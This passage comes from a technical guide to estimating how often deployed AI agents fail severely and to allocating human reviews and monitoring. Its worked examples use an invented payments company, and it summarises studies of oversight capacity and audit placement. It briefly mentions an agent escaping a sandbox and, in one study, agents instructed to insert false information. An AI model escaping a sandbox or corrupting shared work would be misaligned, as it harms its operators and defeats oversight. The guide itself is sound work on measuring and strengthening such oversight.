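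Deliberately raising the failure rate is itself risky, as Schwarzer and Niekum warn. An agent that is more likely to fail can cause real losses if it can escape the sandbox, as in the Hugging Face incident, whereas a harmful sentence in a test log does little damage. The company should therefore remove real payment credentials from the test environment before running any of these tests.

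## Combining the evidence into one estimate

After its tests, the company has two estimates of class D's residual rate, one from its incident record and one from the tests, adjusted for oversight. Bayesian statistics provides a rule for weighing the two. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate based on everything except the incident record, and then updates it with the record to get a posterior.

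### Gamma-Poisson updating

For counts of rare events, analysts usually choose a gamma distribution as the prior. If λ is the failure rate per task, the gamma density is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ), where a is the shape and b is the rate parameter. The Poisson probability of k failures in n tasks is proportional to λᵏ e^(−nλ). Multiplying the two gives λ^(a+k−1) e^(−(b+n)λ), which is another gamma distribution, with shape a + k and rate parameter b + n. Its mean is

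posterior mean = (a + k) / (b + n)

The prior therefore acts like an earlier record of *b* tasks with *a* failures. An analyst who prefers to specify a mean *m* and a standard deviation *s* can set *a* = (*m*/*s*)² and *b* = *m*/*s*², as *Ratio of counts vs ratio of rates in Poisson processes* (2020) recommends.

The posterior mean is also a weighted average of the observed rate and the prior mean, with a weight of n/(n + b) on the observed rate. *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference* (Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2006) applies this to banks' losses from failed processes, people and systems. In its example, an expert expects 0.5 losses a year and thinks there is a two-in-three chance that the true rate is between 0.25 and 0.75. A gamma distribution with a = 3.4 and b = 6.8 years fits this opinion. The estimate falls to 0.44 after one year without a loss and to 0.39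 after two.

They also simulated 15 years of losses at a true rate of 0.6 a year. The first four years happened to have no losses, so the observed rate was zero, while the Bayesian estimate was about 0.32. This example makes the method look better than it otherwise might, because the expert's estimate of 0.5 was close to the true rate from the start.

### One prior for every class

Suppose the company uses the same prior for all four classes, with a = 0.5 and b = 1.5 million. The prior mean is 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, which is the company's overall rate of four severe failures in 12 million tasks.

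| Task class | Observed rate | Weight on the observed rate | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 85% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| B | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 67% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| C | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 26% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| D | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4% | 9.6 × 10⁻⁷ |

Class D's estimate falls by a factor of 17 and ends up below class C's. The prior carries as much weight as 1.5 million tasks at the company-wide rate, so it far outweighs the 60,000 real ones. But 95% of the company's tasks are lookups and code changes in test environments, so the company-wide rate is weak evidence about payments. Pooling works well for similar tasks, such as refunds in two currencies, but this prior pools dissimilar tasks.

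The company can detect the problem by calculating how likely its record was under the prior. The chance of at least one severe failure in class D was 1.9%, and the chance of two or more in class C was 2.9%. Both happened, so the prior probably doesn't suit either class. The calculation is also slightly circular, because the company used the same four failures to set the prior mean and to update the prior.

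### A separate prior for class D

Suppose that tests suggest a raw rate of 10⁻⁴ for class D and that planted cases show oversight stopping 90% of severe failures. The expected residual rate is then 10⁻⁵. A prior with a = 0.5 and b = 50,000 has this mean and carries slightly less weight than the year's record. The posterior mean is 1.5/110,000, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. Its 95% interval runs from about 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.2 × 10⁻⁵, so the upper limit is 43 times the lower, compared with 220 times for the record alone. The figures in the earlier examples, a raw rate of one in 3,000 and oversight that stops 95%, would have given a similar posterior mean of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵.

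The posterior still depends heavily on the prior. If the prior mean were ten times lower, b would be 500,000 and the posterior would fall about fivefold, to 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. If the prior mean were ten times higher, the posterior would rise only to 2.3 × 10⁻⁵. With the shape fixed, a lower prior mean implies more imaginary tasks without a failure, so the evidence gets less weight when the prior is optimistic than when it is pessimistic.

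The company's combined rates are 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ for class A, 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ for class B and 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ for class C, all using the shared prior, and 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ for class D, using its own prior. At current volumes, these rates imply 2.9 severe failures a year, compared with the four that occurred. Most of the difference is in class C, whose rate may well be too low. Class C should get its own prior as soon as the company has tests for outbound messages and record changes.

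Class A's rate depends heavily on the choice of a. With no failures, the posterior mean is a/(b + n), so setting a to 0.1 or 1 while keeping the prior mean the same would give 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ or 8.8 × 10⁻⁸. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023) describes this sensitivity and calculates bounds that hold for every prior meeting a few conditions. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, take a set of priors and report the worst-case chance that software will run without failing. A company unsure whether class D's prior mean should be 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁴ could likewise plan for the worst case, 2.3 × 10⁻⁵.

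### Scenario models and expert judgement

Where the company has no tests, it can build a prior from a scenario, a chain of steps from a hazard to a harm. Suppose one class D request in 500 contains a forged invoice, the agent accepts a tenth of these, and half of the accepted invoices exceed $100,000. Multiplying these three fractions gives a raw rate of 10⁻⁴ per request. If approvers and monitors together miss one in ten of these cases, the residual rate is 10⁻⁵.

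Each probability has to be conditional on the steps before it. For example, the approvers' miss rate should be the rate for forged invoices good enough to fool the agent, which approvers probably miss more often than forged invoices in general. The analyst must also include every scenario in the total, including the agent deleting a live database, because omitting one treats its probability as zero.

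In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine such models of cyberattacks in which criminals use AI. Each model combines the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. For one model, of a ransomware attack on a smaller business, they invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert gave 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident the expert was that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and revised their estimates.

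Murray and colleagues fitted a distribution to each answer, then ran simulations that each took all the factors from a single expert. This kept an expert's pessimistic answers about different factors together in the same simulation. Averaging each factor separately across experts would have hidden how far apart their totals were.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues also had Claude play five different experts. It roughly matched the human experts on probabilities, but it gave lower figures for quantities and was less uncertain. The lower uncertainty is a drawback in a prior, because a prior that is too narrow gives the real record too little weight.

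These comparisons show whether experts agree with one another and with a language model, but not whether the experts are right. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), two groups of experts estimated different probabilities from the same benchmark results, and one group was more cautious. The paper suggests that the main uncertainty may be about which measurements matter in real use. If so, more benchmark scores would not bring the groups' estimates closer together.

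Nuclear power offers a better test of scenario models, because engineers have used them there for decades. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, compared the models' predictions with the record. The most pessimistic prediction was one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, or 1 to 1.5 accidents in the 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years up to then. Three had occurred, or five if the three damaged reactors at Fukushima count separately. Three would not be very surprising, since the chance of at least that many would be 8% to 19% if the prediction were correct. The models also predicted about 0.1 large releases of radioactivity, but there had been two to four, and the chance of even two would be only about 1% if that prediction were correct.

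However, the predictions were for light-water reactors, and Chernobyl's reactor was a different type. Without Chernobyl, and with Fukushima counted once, the record has one large release, which has a roughly 10% to 14% chance under those predictions. Sornette and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from such small numbers. Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, concludes more confidently that the record rules out the industry's predictions, even if safety standards varied over time and between regions. On either view, the predictions were too low, as one would expect from models that leave out some scenarios, so the company should suspect that its own scenario total is also too low.

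### Loss distributions from other fields

The nuclear models were least accurate on the size of losses. Sornette and colleagues used a database of 99 nuclear events, most of which were far less serious than a meltdown. The chance of a loss above S was proportional to S^(−0.7), which corresponds to a tail index ξ of about 1.4. The models had underestimated the frequency of losses above $1 billion by a factor of about 100. After Chernobyl, the frequency of events dropped by roughly 70%, but large losses did not become detectably rarer relative to small ones.

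The paper explains the heavy tail by cascades, in which one failure sets off another and the damage multiplies. In a simplified version of its model, if each loss has a one-in-five chance of growing tenfold, and the larger loss has the same chance of growing again, the exponent is 0.7. The model could also describe an agent that repeats a mistake across more and more systems. If the company's severe losses followed this exponent, 4% of them would exceed $10 million, or about one every six years. That figure would be hard to defend for payments, because an account balance or a bank's daily cap would stop the loss from growing.

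*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes borrowing distributions from more similar processes. To model a warehouse robot run by AI, an analyst could begin with data on ordinary robots, add a small probability ε of an extreme failure drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution, and refit the model as data arrive. For the company, the starting point might be losses from payments made by its own staff. Perrier demonstrates the approach on a simulated logistics pipeline, and nobody has yet compared a borrowed distribution with real losses from AI. Experts also have to choose ε and the tail parameter ξ, which determine the worst losses in the model.

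Shevchenko and Wüthrich point out that data from other firms have a survival bias, because firms that collapsed usually aren't in the databases. So the largest losses are the most likely to be missing.

The analyst can update a borrowed tail with the same kind of formula as a failure rate. If losses above a threshold u follow a power law with exponent θ = 1/ξ, and the prior for θ is a gamma distribution with shape c and rate parameter d, the posterior mean after n losses Xᵢ is

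(c + n) / (d + Σ ln(Xᵢ/u))

Suppose the analyst estimates θ = 1 from another industry and gives this estimate the weight of five losses, so c and d are both 5. The logarithms of the 20 losses that the company pooled with similar firms add up to 10, so those losses alone give an estimate of θ = 2. The posterior mean is 25/15, or 1.67. The chance that a severe loss exceeds $10 million is 0.01^θ, which is 1% at θ = 1, 0.01% at θ = 2 and 0.05% at the posterior mean. Averaging over the remaining uncertainty in θ raises the 0.05% to 0.12%, because low values of θ increase the chance by more than high values reduce it.

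### Losses estimated for insurance

Insurers need estimates for individual customers and tasks. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, estimate them from traces, the step-by-step records of what agents did. Their rules score each action for how much it affects, how uncertain it is, when it comes in the run and how clearly a loss would be the agent's doing. They multiply this by a score for irreversibility, so an action that only reads data scores zero. The scores determine the probability of a claim, p, and help set the size of the loss, S, which also depends on the customer's assets. The expected claim is

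L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

where v reduces the claim when the cause is doubtful, ρ is the share the customer bears, D is the deductible and C is the limit. With a deductible of $50,000 and a limit of $200,000, a loss of $300,000 leads to a claim of at most $200,000. A company that borrows this method for its own estimates should use S rather than L, because it bears the part that insurance doesn't cover.

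In 25,000 simulated runs, prices based on traces were wrong by $569 on average, compared with $17,700 for a single price for everyone. This is weak evidence about real losses, because the simulated losses also came from the rules. A review of 300 loss labels left 295 unchanged, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it did not confirm the dollar amounts. They took the scale of losses from 31 public cases because insurers have no settled claims for AI agents yet.

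On 5,000 real coding runs, the score distinguished bad runs from good ones with an AUROC of 0.637, while a neural network trained on raw action sequences reached 0.676. Xu and colleagues accept the lower AUROC because an insurer can explain the score to a customer. For the company, the method is more useful for comparing potential losses across tasks than for setting class D's failure rate.

### The case against numbers

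One objection to all these priors is that they turn guesses into figures that look like measurements. Class D's rate changes fivefold depending on the prior, but a reader who sees only "1.4 × 10⁻⁵" would not know that. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, warns that its experts may be less well calibrated than trained forecasters and more worried than other experts. Named researchers' estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe range from effectively zero to 99%, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

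Murray and colleagues reply that published numbers let experts find the exact step on which they disagree, whereas two people who both call a risk "moderate" may not notice that they disagree. Touzet and colleagues add that numbers let experts state how uncertain an estimate is, but warn that people give precise figures too much weight.

The reply is convincing for a question like class D's, because the company can test several of the steps, for example by counting forged invoices and measuring how many the approvers miss. The reply is much less convincing for an event that nobody can break down into testable steps. Even for class D, the company should publish the prior and the range of results beside the estimate, so that a manager can see how much of it is judgement.

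### Failures with a shared cause

The combined rates are averages, so they don't show whether failures happen one at a time or in clusters. Suppose the company averages two independent severe failures a year and, about once every five years, a faulty model update causes ten more at once. The average is still four a year, but the chance of ten or more in one year is at least 18%, compared with 0.8% if all failures were independent. The company's single year with four failures fits either pattern.

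Adding more tasks or customers doesn't average away the risk of a common shock, one that affects them all. Xu and colleagues show that if such a shock occurs with probability q, the variance of the average loss approaches q(1 − q) times the squared difference between the mean losses with and without the shock as the number of customers grows. They conclude that insurers need limits, reinsurance or public support for such losses.

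Several experiments suggest that AI systems share many of their errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running the same model. If the correlation is ρ, N agents are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, so ten such agents are worth about 1.4. Using models from different developers may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some of this correlation could come from questions that were hard to predict, but *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers also choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance.

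Shared errors matter most when one model checks another. Reliability engineers sometimes use a beta-factor model, which assigns a fixed fraction of failures to a shared cause. If two monitors each miss 10% of severe failures and a fifth of those misses have a shared cause, about 2.6% of severe failures get past both, compared with 1% if the misses were independent. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that this fraction is difficult to estimate from rare failures. Planted cases can help if the company records which monitors missed each one.

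For past incidents, the analyst can estimate the rate of causes separately from the number of failures per cause. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) uses a gamma prior for the rate and another prior for how many components fail together. If one broken template caused both of class C's failures, they count as one event, and the shared prior gives 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ events per task. At 1.4 failures per event, that is about 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ failures per task, close to the 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ calculated earlier. The average hardly changes, but the company should expect fewer bad months, with more failures in each.

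### Old models and old checks

A new model makes the old record less relevant. One simple correction is to count each old task and failure as a fraction δ of a new one, so the posterior mean becomes (a + δk)/(b + δn). With δ = 0.5, class D's estimate falls only from 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, but the ratio of the top of its 95% interval to the bottom rises from 43 to about 146. There is no formula for choosing δ, so the analyst should try several values.

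Discounting widens the interval without shifting the estimate, so it is the wrong correction when the company knows which way the rate has moved. If oversight now stops 80% of severe failures instead of 90%, class D's rate should double to 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. If oversight stays the same but the new model makes 2.2 times as many attempts, as in the replay example, the rate should rise to 3.0 × 10⁻⁵. Shevchenko and Wüthrich account for known changes by letting an expert replace the posterior whenever a bank introduces a new control, then using the replacement as the prior for later data.

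### Scoring forecasts of rare failures

Severe failures are too rare to show quickly which estimate was better. At class D's volume, a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ implies 0.82 failures a year and a rate of 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ implies 0.16. A year without a failure favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.9, and a year with one failure favours the higher rate by a factor of 2.6. Evidence favouring the correct rate by 20 to 1 would take about four and a half years on average to accumulate if the higher rate is correct, and seven and a half if the lower one is. Even in four and a half years, a company that changes models every four months would replace its model more than a dozen times.

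Some common scores are useless for judging forecasts of failure on single tasks. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. In a year with one failure in 60,000 tasks, forecasting zero for every task scores almost as well as forecasting the true rate. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so one failure after a forecast of zero gives an infinite penalty.

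It is more practical to score the parts of the estimate that produce frequent results. *A Bayesian Escalation Model to Predict Nuclear Accidents and Risk* treats severe accidents as lesser incidents that escalated, so data on the lesser incidents also inform the forecast. Before each quarter, the company could write down how many near misses will occur, how many planted cases will get past the checks, and how many losses will exceed $10,000, according to its estimate. If its 90% intervals contained the results only half the time, its interval for severe failures would deserve little trust. Good scores on these parts would be encouraging but wouldn't confirm how often a lesser loss becomes severe.

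### When the evidence disagrees

The updating formula always produces a number, even when its inputs contradict each other. If class D had four severe failures in a year, the record would give a rate of 6.7 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ from the prior. The posterior mean would be 4.1 × 10⁻⁵, a value between the two that neither source supports. Four or more failures would have had a 3% chance under the prior, so the company should look for a mistake before it uses the posterior mean.

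| Disagreement | What it may mean | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| More severe failures than tests and oversight figures predict | The tests omit a kind of failure, or real failures are harder to catch than planted ones | Whether the tests and planted cases include anything like the real failures |
| Many failures in tests but few near misses in real work | The test cases are too dangerous, or nobody records near misses | A replay of ordinary tasks without oversight |
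| A replay shows a worse model but incidents don't increase | Too little time has passed, or the checks stop the extra attempts | The number of near misses since the change |
| A severe failure in a task whose summary suggested a small maximum loss | The summary has a permission or limit wrong | The system that grants the permission |
| Public incidents of a kind the company has never had | The company has too little exposure, better controls or poor detection | A sandbox test of the same situation |
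| Experts expect far more harm than the data show | They have in mind something that hasn't happened yet, or publicity has influenced them | Their estimates for each step of a written scenario |

A forecast can also match the number of observed failures when its inputs are wrong. With a raw rate of 10⁻⁴ and oversight that stops 90% of attempts, the company should expect six attempts at severe failures a year in class D, of which 0.6 succeed. Suppose its logs show 19 near misses and one severe failure. The one failure fits the forecast well only because two errors nearly cancelled. There were 20 attempts instead of six, and the checks stopped 95% of them instead of 90%. If the company then dropped its approval step, it would have about three times as many severe failures as its tests had led it to expect.

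## Choosing which tasks to review

The combined estimates are one severe failure in about 73,000 tasks for class D and one in about 816,000 for class C. Before the company assigns its 2,000 monthly reviews, it also has to consider how much harm a review could prevent and how long the review would take.

Those reviews cover 0.2% of the company's tasks, a larger share than some AI developers review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that the developers have published. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, people see at most about 0.0001% of the total. OpenAI's figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding runs went to review.

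### The review-value rule

Suppose a task has a probability p of ending in a severe failure, the average loss would be S, and a review would prevent the loss with probability v. Without a review, the expected loss is pS. With one, it is p(1 − v)S. The review therefore prevents an expected loss of pvS, and dividing by the cost of the review, c, gives its value:

review value = p × S × v / c

The company should start with the task that has the highest review value and work down until the budget runs out. If it reviewed one task and skipped another with a higher value per minute, it could prevent more harm by moving those minutes to the skipped task. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, use the same rule for checking chatbots' answers, and point out that ranking is only an approximation when reviews differ in length, because reviews can't be split. With thousands of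 short reviews this hardly matters, since the loss is never more than the value of the first review that doesn't fit.

Because p comes from the residual rate, v must be the chance of catching a failure that the existing checks missed. A reviewer who spots 90% of all forged invoices might catch only 70% of the ones those checks missed.

### Before the action or after it

A reviewer who spots a bad payment before it is sent can hold it. After it is sent, spotting the mistake helps only if someone can undo it. If reviewers spot 70% of bad payments but the bank can recall only 10% of those, v falls from 70% to 7%. Reviewing a class D payment after it is sent is then worth about as much as reviewing a class C message before the agent sends it.

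A late review is more useful when a loss builds up gradually. If an agent would issue 200 mistaken refunds over a day, a review after the twentieth can stop the other 180. A late review can also reveal a faulty permission that would have caused more losses. The formula leaves out this benefit because it comes from future tasks.

Reviewing actions before they are taken delays the work, so a company can't require it everywhere. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends automatic rules for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external or unfamiliar. If reviewers can't keep up with requests for approval, the operator should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) also treats each request as using some of a limited supply of human attention, but its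 results come from a model, not a study of real reviewers.

The timing of human review also affects how an operator can test a review policy. *READY or Not*, by Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), describes how to find the cheapest policy that meets a reliability target. If people review only finished results, the operator can try out many policies on saved runs. If people step in during a run, they change what happens next, so the operator has to run or simulate the task again.

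Chatrath and colleagues applied the method to 750 medical audits, in which an agent answers a question about a patient's record and a clinician may check the answer. Two AI systems were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, the first needed clinicians to review 39.2% of its answers and the second only 29.6%. The amount of review needed evidently depends on how easily a policy can pick out a system's errors, as well as on how many errors it makes. The method works here because about a quarter of the answers were wrong. For severe failures, even 750 cases without one would establish only that the rate is below 0.4%, which is about 300 times class D's estimated rate.

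### Allocating the company's reviews

Suppose every severe failure costs $300,000, all reviews take the same time, and a review before the action prevents 70% of the severe failures that would otherwise occur. The table shows what the company would gain by spending its whole budget on one class.

| Tasks reviewed | Severe failures prevented a month | Time to prevent one | Expected loss prevented per review |
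|---|---|---|---|
| Class A only | 0.00007 | 1,180 years | $0.01 |
| Class B only | 0.0005 | 179 years | $0.07 |
| Class C only | 0.0017 | 49 years | $0.26 |
| Class D only | 0.019 | 4.4 years | $2.86 |
| Random choice from all tasks | 0.0003 | 246 years | $0.05 |

Using all 2,000 reviews on class D prevents 56 times as many severe failures as choosing tasks at random. Splitting the reviews evenly between classes C and D would lose almost half of this benefit. The company should therefore review only class D, apart from a small random sample to check its estimates, until it has covered all 5,000 of the class's monthly tasks.

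Even so, these reviews prevent only about one severe failure every four years, lowering the expected number from 2.9 a year to 2.7. If a review takes five minutes and costs $5, the company also spends more on reviewing random class D tasks than it saves by preventing severe losses, though the reviews would catch some smaller errors too. The company has had too few losses to rule out an average severe loss of $725,000. If that were the average, each review would prevent $6.92 of expected loss, which is more than it costs.

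The company can prevent many more failures per review by choosing which class D requests to review. In the sandbox tests described earlier, all the failures involved changes to a supplier's bank details, which come up in 1% of class D requests, or about 50 a month. If those requests carry all of the class's risk, reviewing them would prevent 0.048 severe failures a month, 2.5 times as many as reviewing 2,000 random class D requests. The tests couldn't rule out a substantial risk in ordinary payments, but even if the 50 requests carried only half of the risk, reviewing them would still prevent 0.024 failures a month.

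### When the ranking changes

If severe failures are equally harmful on average in both classes, class D ranks first by a factor of 11. Class C would rank first if its severe failures were more than 11 times as harmful on average. This is possible, because a bank's daily cap might limit the loss from payments, while one message could expose every customer's records. Class C would also rank first if a review took more than 11 times as long in class D, or if reviewers could prevent only 6% of the failures in class D.

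The table shows how the comparison depends on the estimated failure rates, again for 2,000 reviews a month.

| Rates used | Failures prevented in class D | Failures prevented in class C | Class C comes first if its failures cost at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined estimates | 0.019 | 0.0017 | 11 times as much |
| Prior mean for D ten times higher | 0.032 | 0.0017 | 19 times as much |
| Prior mean for D ten times lower | 0.0038 | 0.0017 | 2.2 times as much |
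| Prior mean for D ten times lower, observed rate for C | 0.0038 | 0.0052 | 0.7 times as much |

In the last row, class C comes first even at equal severity. This case is plausible because the estimate of class C's combined rate is probably too low. Testing outbound messages could therefore change the company's plan more than another month of counting failures in class D.

If we take the combined estimates and their uncertainty at face value, there is a 96% chance that class D has a higher failure rate than class C. The benefit of reviewing class D is much less certain. Across the 95% interval for its failure rate, the time it would take 2,000 reviews a month to prevent one severe failure ranges from 17 months to 61 years.

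The evidence for reviewing class A last is better. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* found that the vast majority of severe incidents with coding agents occurred in tasks that change a system's state, and comparatively few in read-only tasks. The counts come from public bug reports and don't show how often agents did each kind of task, but the company's own record supports the same conclusion.

An average loss may also be the wrong measure of severity. A company that could survive many $300,000 losses but not one $50 million loss might first review every task that could cause the larger loss. Chatrath and colleagues let the operator set a limit on tail risk, such as the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, alongside the reliability target.

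### Ranking by risk or by review value

Park and colleagues tested whether ranking answers by review value works better than ranking them by the probability of error alone. They built 720 answers from public collections of financial questions and scientific claims. Half were correct, and half contained a planted error of one of five kinds, such as a changed number or a claim broader than its evidence. A reviewer could check 144 of the answers (20%).

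| Ranking | Wrong answers left unreviewed | Wrong answers left unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| By risk alone | 0.605 | 0.881 |
| By review value | 0.600 | 0.716 |

With 144 reviews, at most 40% of the 360 wrong answers could be caught, and both rankings came close to that limit. However, they selected different errors. Ranking by risk selected about 43 that could be repaired using the evidence, while ranking by review value selected about 102.

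The size of this difference depends heavily on assumptions. Park and colleagues did not have people make the repairs, but assumed that a changed number could always be repaired from the evidence and that an overbroad claim never could. They also set the ranking scores by hand for each kind of error, with 1.00 for changed numbers and 0.09 for overbroad claims, so the ranking and the measure of success partly shared the same assumptions. When they raised the two judgments behind each score by 0.2, ranking by review value lost its advantage (0.888 unrepaired, against 0.881 for ranking by risk). With random changes of up to 0.3, it stayed ahead in 84% of trials.

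A more important result for severe failures is that ranking by review value did worse when Park and colleagues weighted each unreviewed error by its assumed severity. It left 0.668 of the weighted total unreviewed, compared with 0.549. The errors they considered most severe were also among the hardest to repair, so this ranking often passed over them. The problem should be smaller for payments, because a reviewer can hold a suspicious payment without knowing the right account number, whereas the benchmark gave no credit for stopping a wrong answer without correcting it.

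Workplace inspections provide real-world evidence on how to choose what to review. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) chose some inspections at random, which allowed Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) to measure their effect in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. They calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where it could expect inspections to prevent the most. Inspecting the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well.

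The two rankings agree when reviews prevent about the same share of harm for every task. The company can therefore start by ranking tasks by expected loss, then adjust for v where it has good reason to, such as when a task involves a payment that nobody can reverse.

### Learning which tests to repeat

The company must also decide which test cases to run, and it can use the results of earlier cases to choose later ones. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, studied this choice with 70 scenarios in which an agent handles a simulated airline customer's request. They recorded 824 trials, six to 17 per scenario, then replayed them to compare ways of choosing the next trial.

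Each scenario was described before any trial by 17 features, such as whether it involved a payment, an irreversible action or a change of date. A fixed rule turned some of these features into an impact score: 5 for a task that required an irreversible action, 4 for a change with a payment or confirmation, 3 for any other change, and 1 for a request that only reads data. The aim was to find failures with the highest total impact.

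Their method builds on Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933. It works as follows:

1. Give every scenario a probability distribution for its failure rate. At the start this is Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely.
2. Draw one random failure rate from each scenario's distribution.
3. Multiply each draw by the scenario's impact score, and run the scenario with the highest product.
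4. If the agent fails, add 1 to the first number in that scenario's distribution. If it succeeds, add 1 to the second.
5. Return to step 2.

The random draws make the method try uncertain scenarios without wasting many trials on safe ones. For example, if an irreversible task has passed three times, its estimated failure rate follows a Beta(1, 4) distribution, with an average of 0.2. Because its impact score is 5, the task would still rank above an untested read-only task in 67% of draws, and less often after more passes.

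Maji and Ghose Chowdhury added the features by fitting a logistic regression to all the results so far. Its prediction for each scenario counts as two extra trials. If it predicts an 80% failure rate for an untested scenario, that scenario's distribution starts at Beta(2.6, 1.4) instead of Beta(1, 1).

With 50 trials, this version found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a tester with perfect foresight could have found, compared with 25% for uniform testing. A much simpler rule, which usually ran the scenario with the highest product of impact score and observed failure rate, found 82%. Ignoring impact reduced this to 66%. The full method and the simple rule did not differ significantly at 100 to 200 trials, but at 300 trials the full method found 90% and the simple rule 83%.

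These results are much less impressive for rare failures, because failures were common in the experiment. The agent was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the published costs imply that about 42% of the trials in uniform testing failed. The score also counts five failures of the same scenario as five discoveries. Uniform testing ran its 50 trials on 50 different scenarios, while the adaptive methods could retest scenarios that had already failed. A company that fixes the faults it finds would value those repeats less. The impact scores came from the rule, so the experiment can't show whether the method finds the failures with the greatest real impact.

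Starting from a Beta(1, 1) prior would not work for class D's severe failures. After 1,000 tasks without a failure, the estimated rate would still be about one in 1,000, some 70 times too high, and the company would have learned little about which tasks were safer. The same prior could work in the sandbox, where 33 of 1,000 tests with changed bank details failed. For live reviews, the company could draw failure rates from its combined estimates. Class C's rate would then exceed class D's in about 4% of draws, so class C would still get an occasional review.

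### Where to check within a long run

After choosing a task to review, an operator must also decide when to review it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before someone intervenes. For longer runs, checking every step takes a lot of work, but if the operator checks only the final result, an early mistake may already have affected everything after it.

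BRA-Audit, a method by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), spreads a fixed number of checks over a run in which several agents use each other's work. A language model does the checking, but the calculation could apply to people too. Each output has a weight:

weight = rounds since the agent's last check × (1 + number of later outputs that depend on it)

For each output, the method adds up the weights of all the unchecked work that the output depends on. The total across all outputs in the run is the unchecked exposure. The method places the first check where it reduces this total most, recalculates, and then places the next one.

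In a chain of ten steps, where each depends on the one before and all have gone equally long since the last check, the weights run from 10 for the first step to 1 for the last. The best place for the first check is after step 4, where it removes 53% of the exposure, because a much earlier check would cover little work and a much later one would protect little. The second check should come after step 7, where it removes another 12%.

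Wang, Lin and colleagues tested the method by instructing a fifth of the agents to insert false information. On logic problems, the attack cut the average score from 0.92 to 0.39. Checking 40% of the possible points raised it to 0.86 when BRA-Audit chose the points and to 0.82 when they were chosen at random, using similar compute. On a research task, the scores were 0.90 and 0.82. BRA-Audit processed 17% to 41% less text than two methods that check much more, though those methods usually scored slightly higher. In runs of the logic problems without an attack, the false alarm rate rose from zero when the method checked 20% of the points to 4.7% at 40% and 12% when it checked all of them.

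The planted faults were frequent and meant to spread, so the test is weak evidence about a single rare mistake. The weights also ignore severity. No later step depends on a payment at the end of a task, so the payment would get the lowest weight even if it moved $1 million. The company should therefore always put one check just before any irreversible action and use a method like BRA-Audit to place the rest. An early check could still be worthwhile in a long payment task, for example when the agent accepts an invoice as genuine.

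### When to re-estimate

The ranking becomes outdated when its inputs change, so the company should recalculate it after any of these events instead of waiting until the next month.

| Event | What to re-estimate | Effect in the invented deployment |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The raw rate, by replaying past tasks through both models | If the new model makes 2.2 times as many attempts, reviews of class D prevent 0.042 severe failures a month instead of 0.019 |
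| New permission or tool | The task class and the largest possible loss | Code changes with access to live systems move from class B to class D |
| Change in oversight | The share of failures that the checks stop | If the share falls from 90% to 80%, each review of class D prevents $5.73 of expected loss instead of $2.86 |
| Change in the kind of requests | How often risky features occur | If 3% of class D requests change bank details instead of 1%, the 50 most urgent reviews become 150 |
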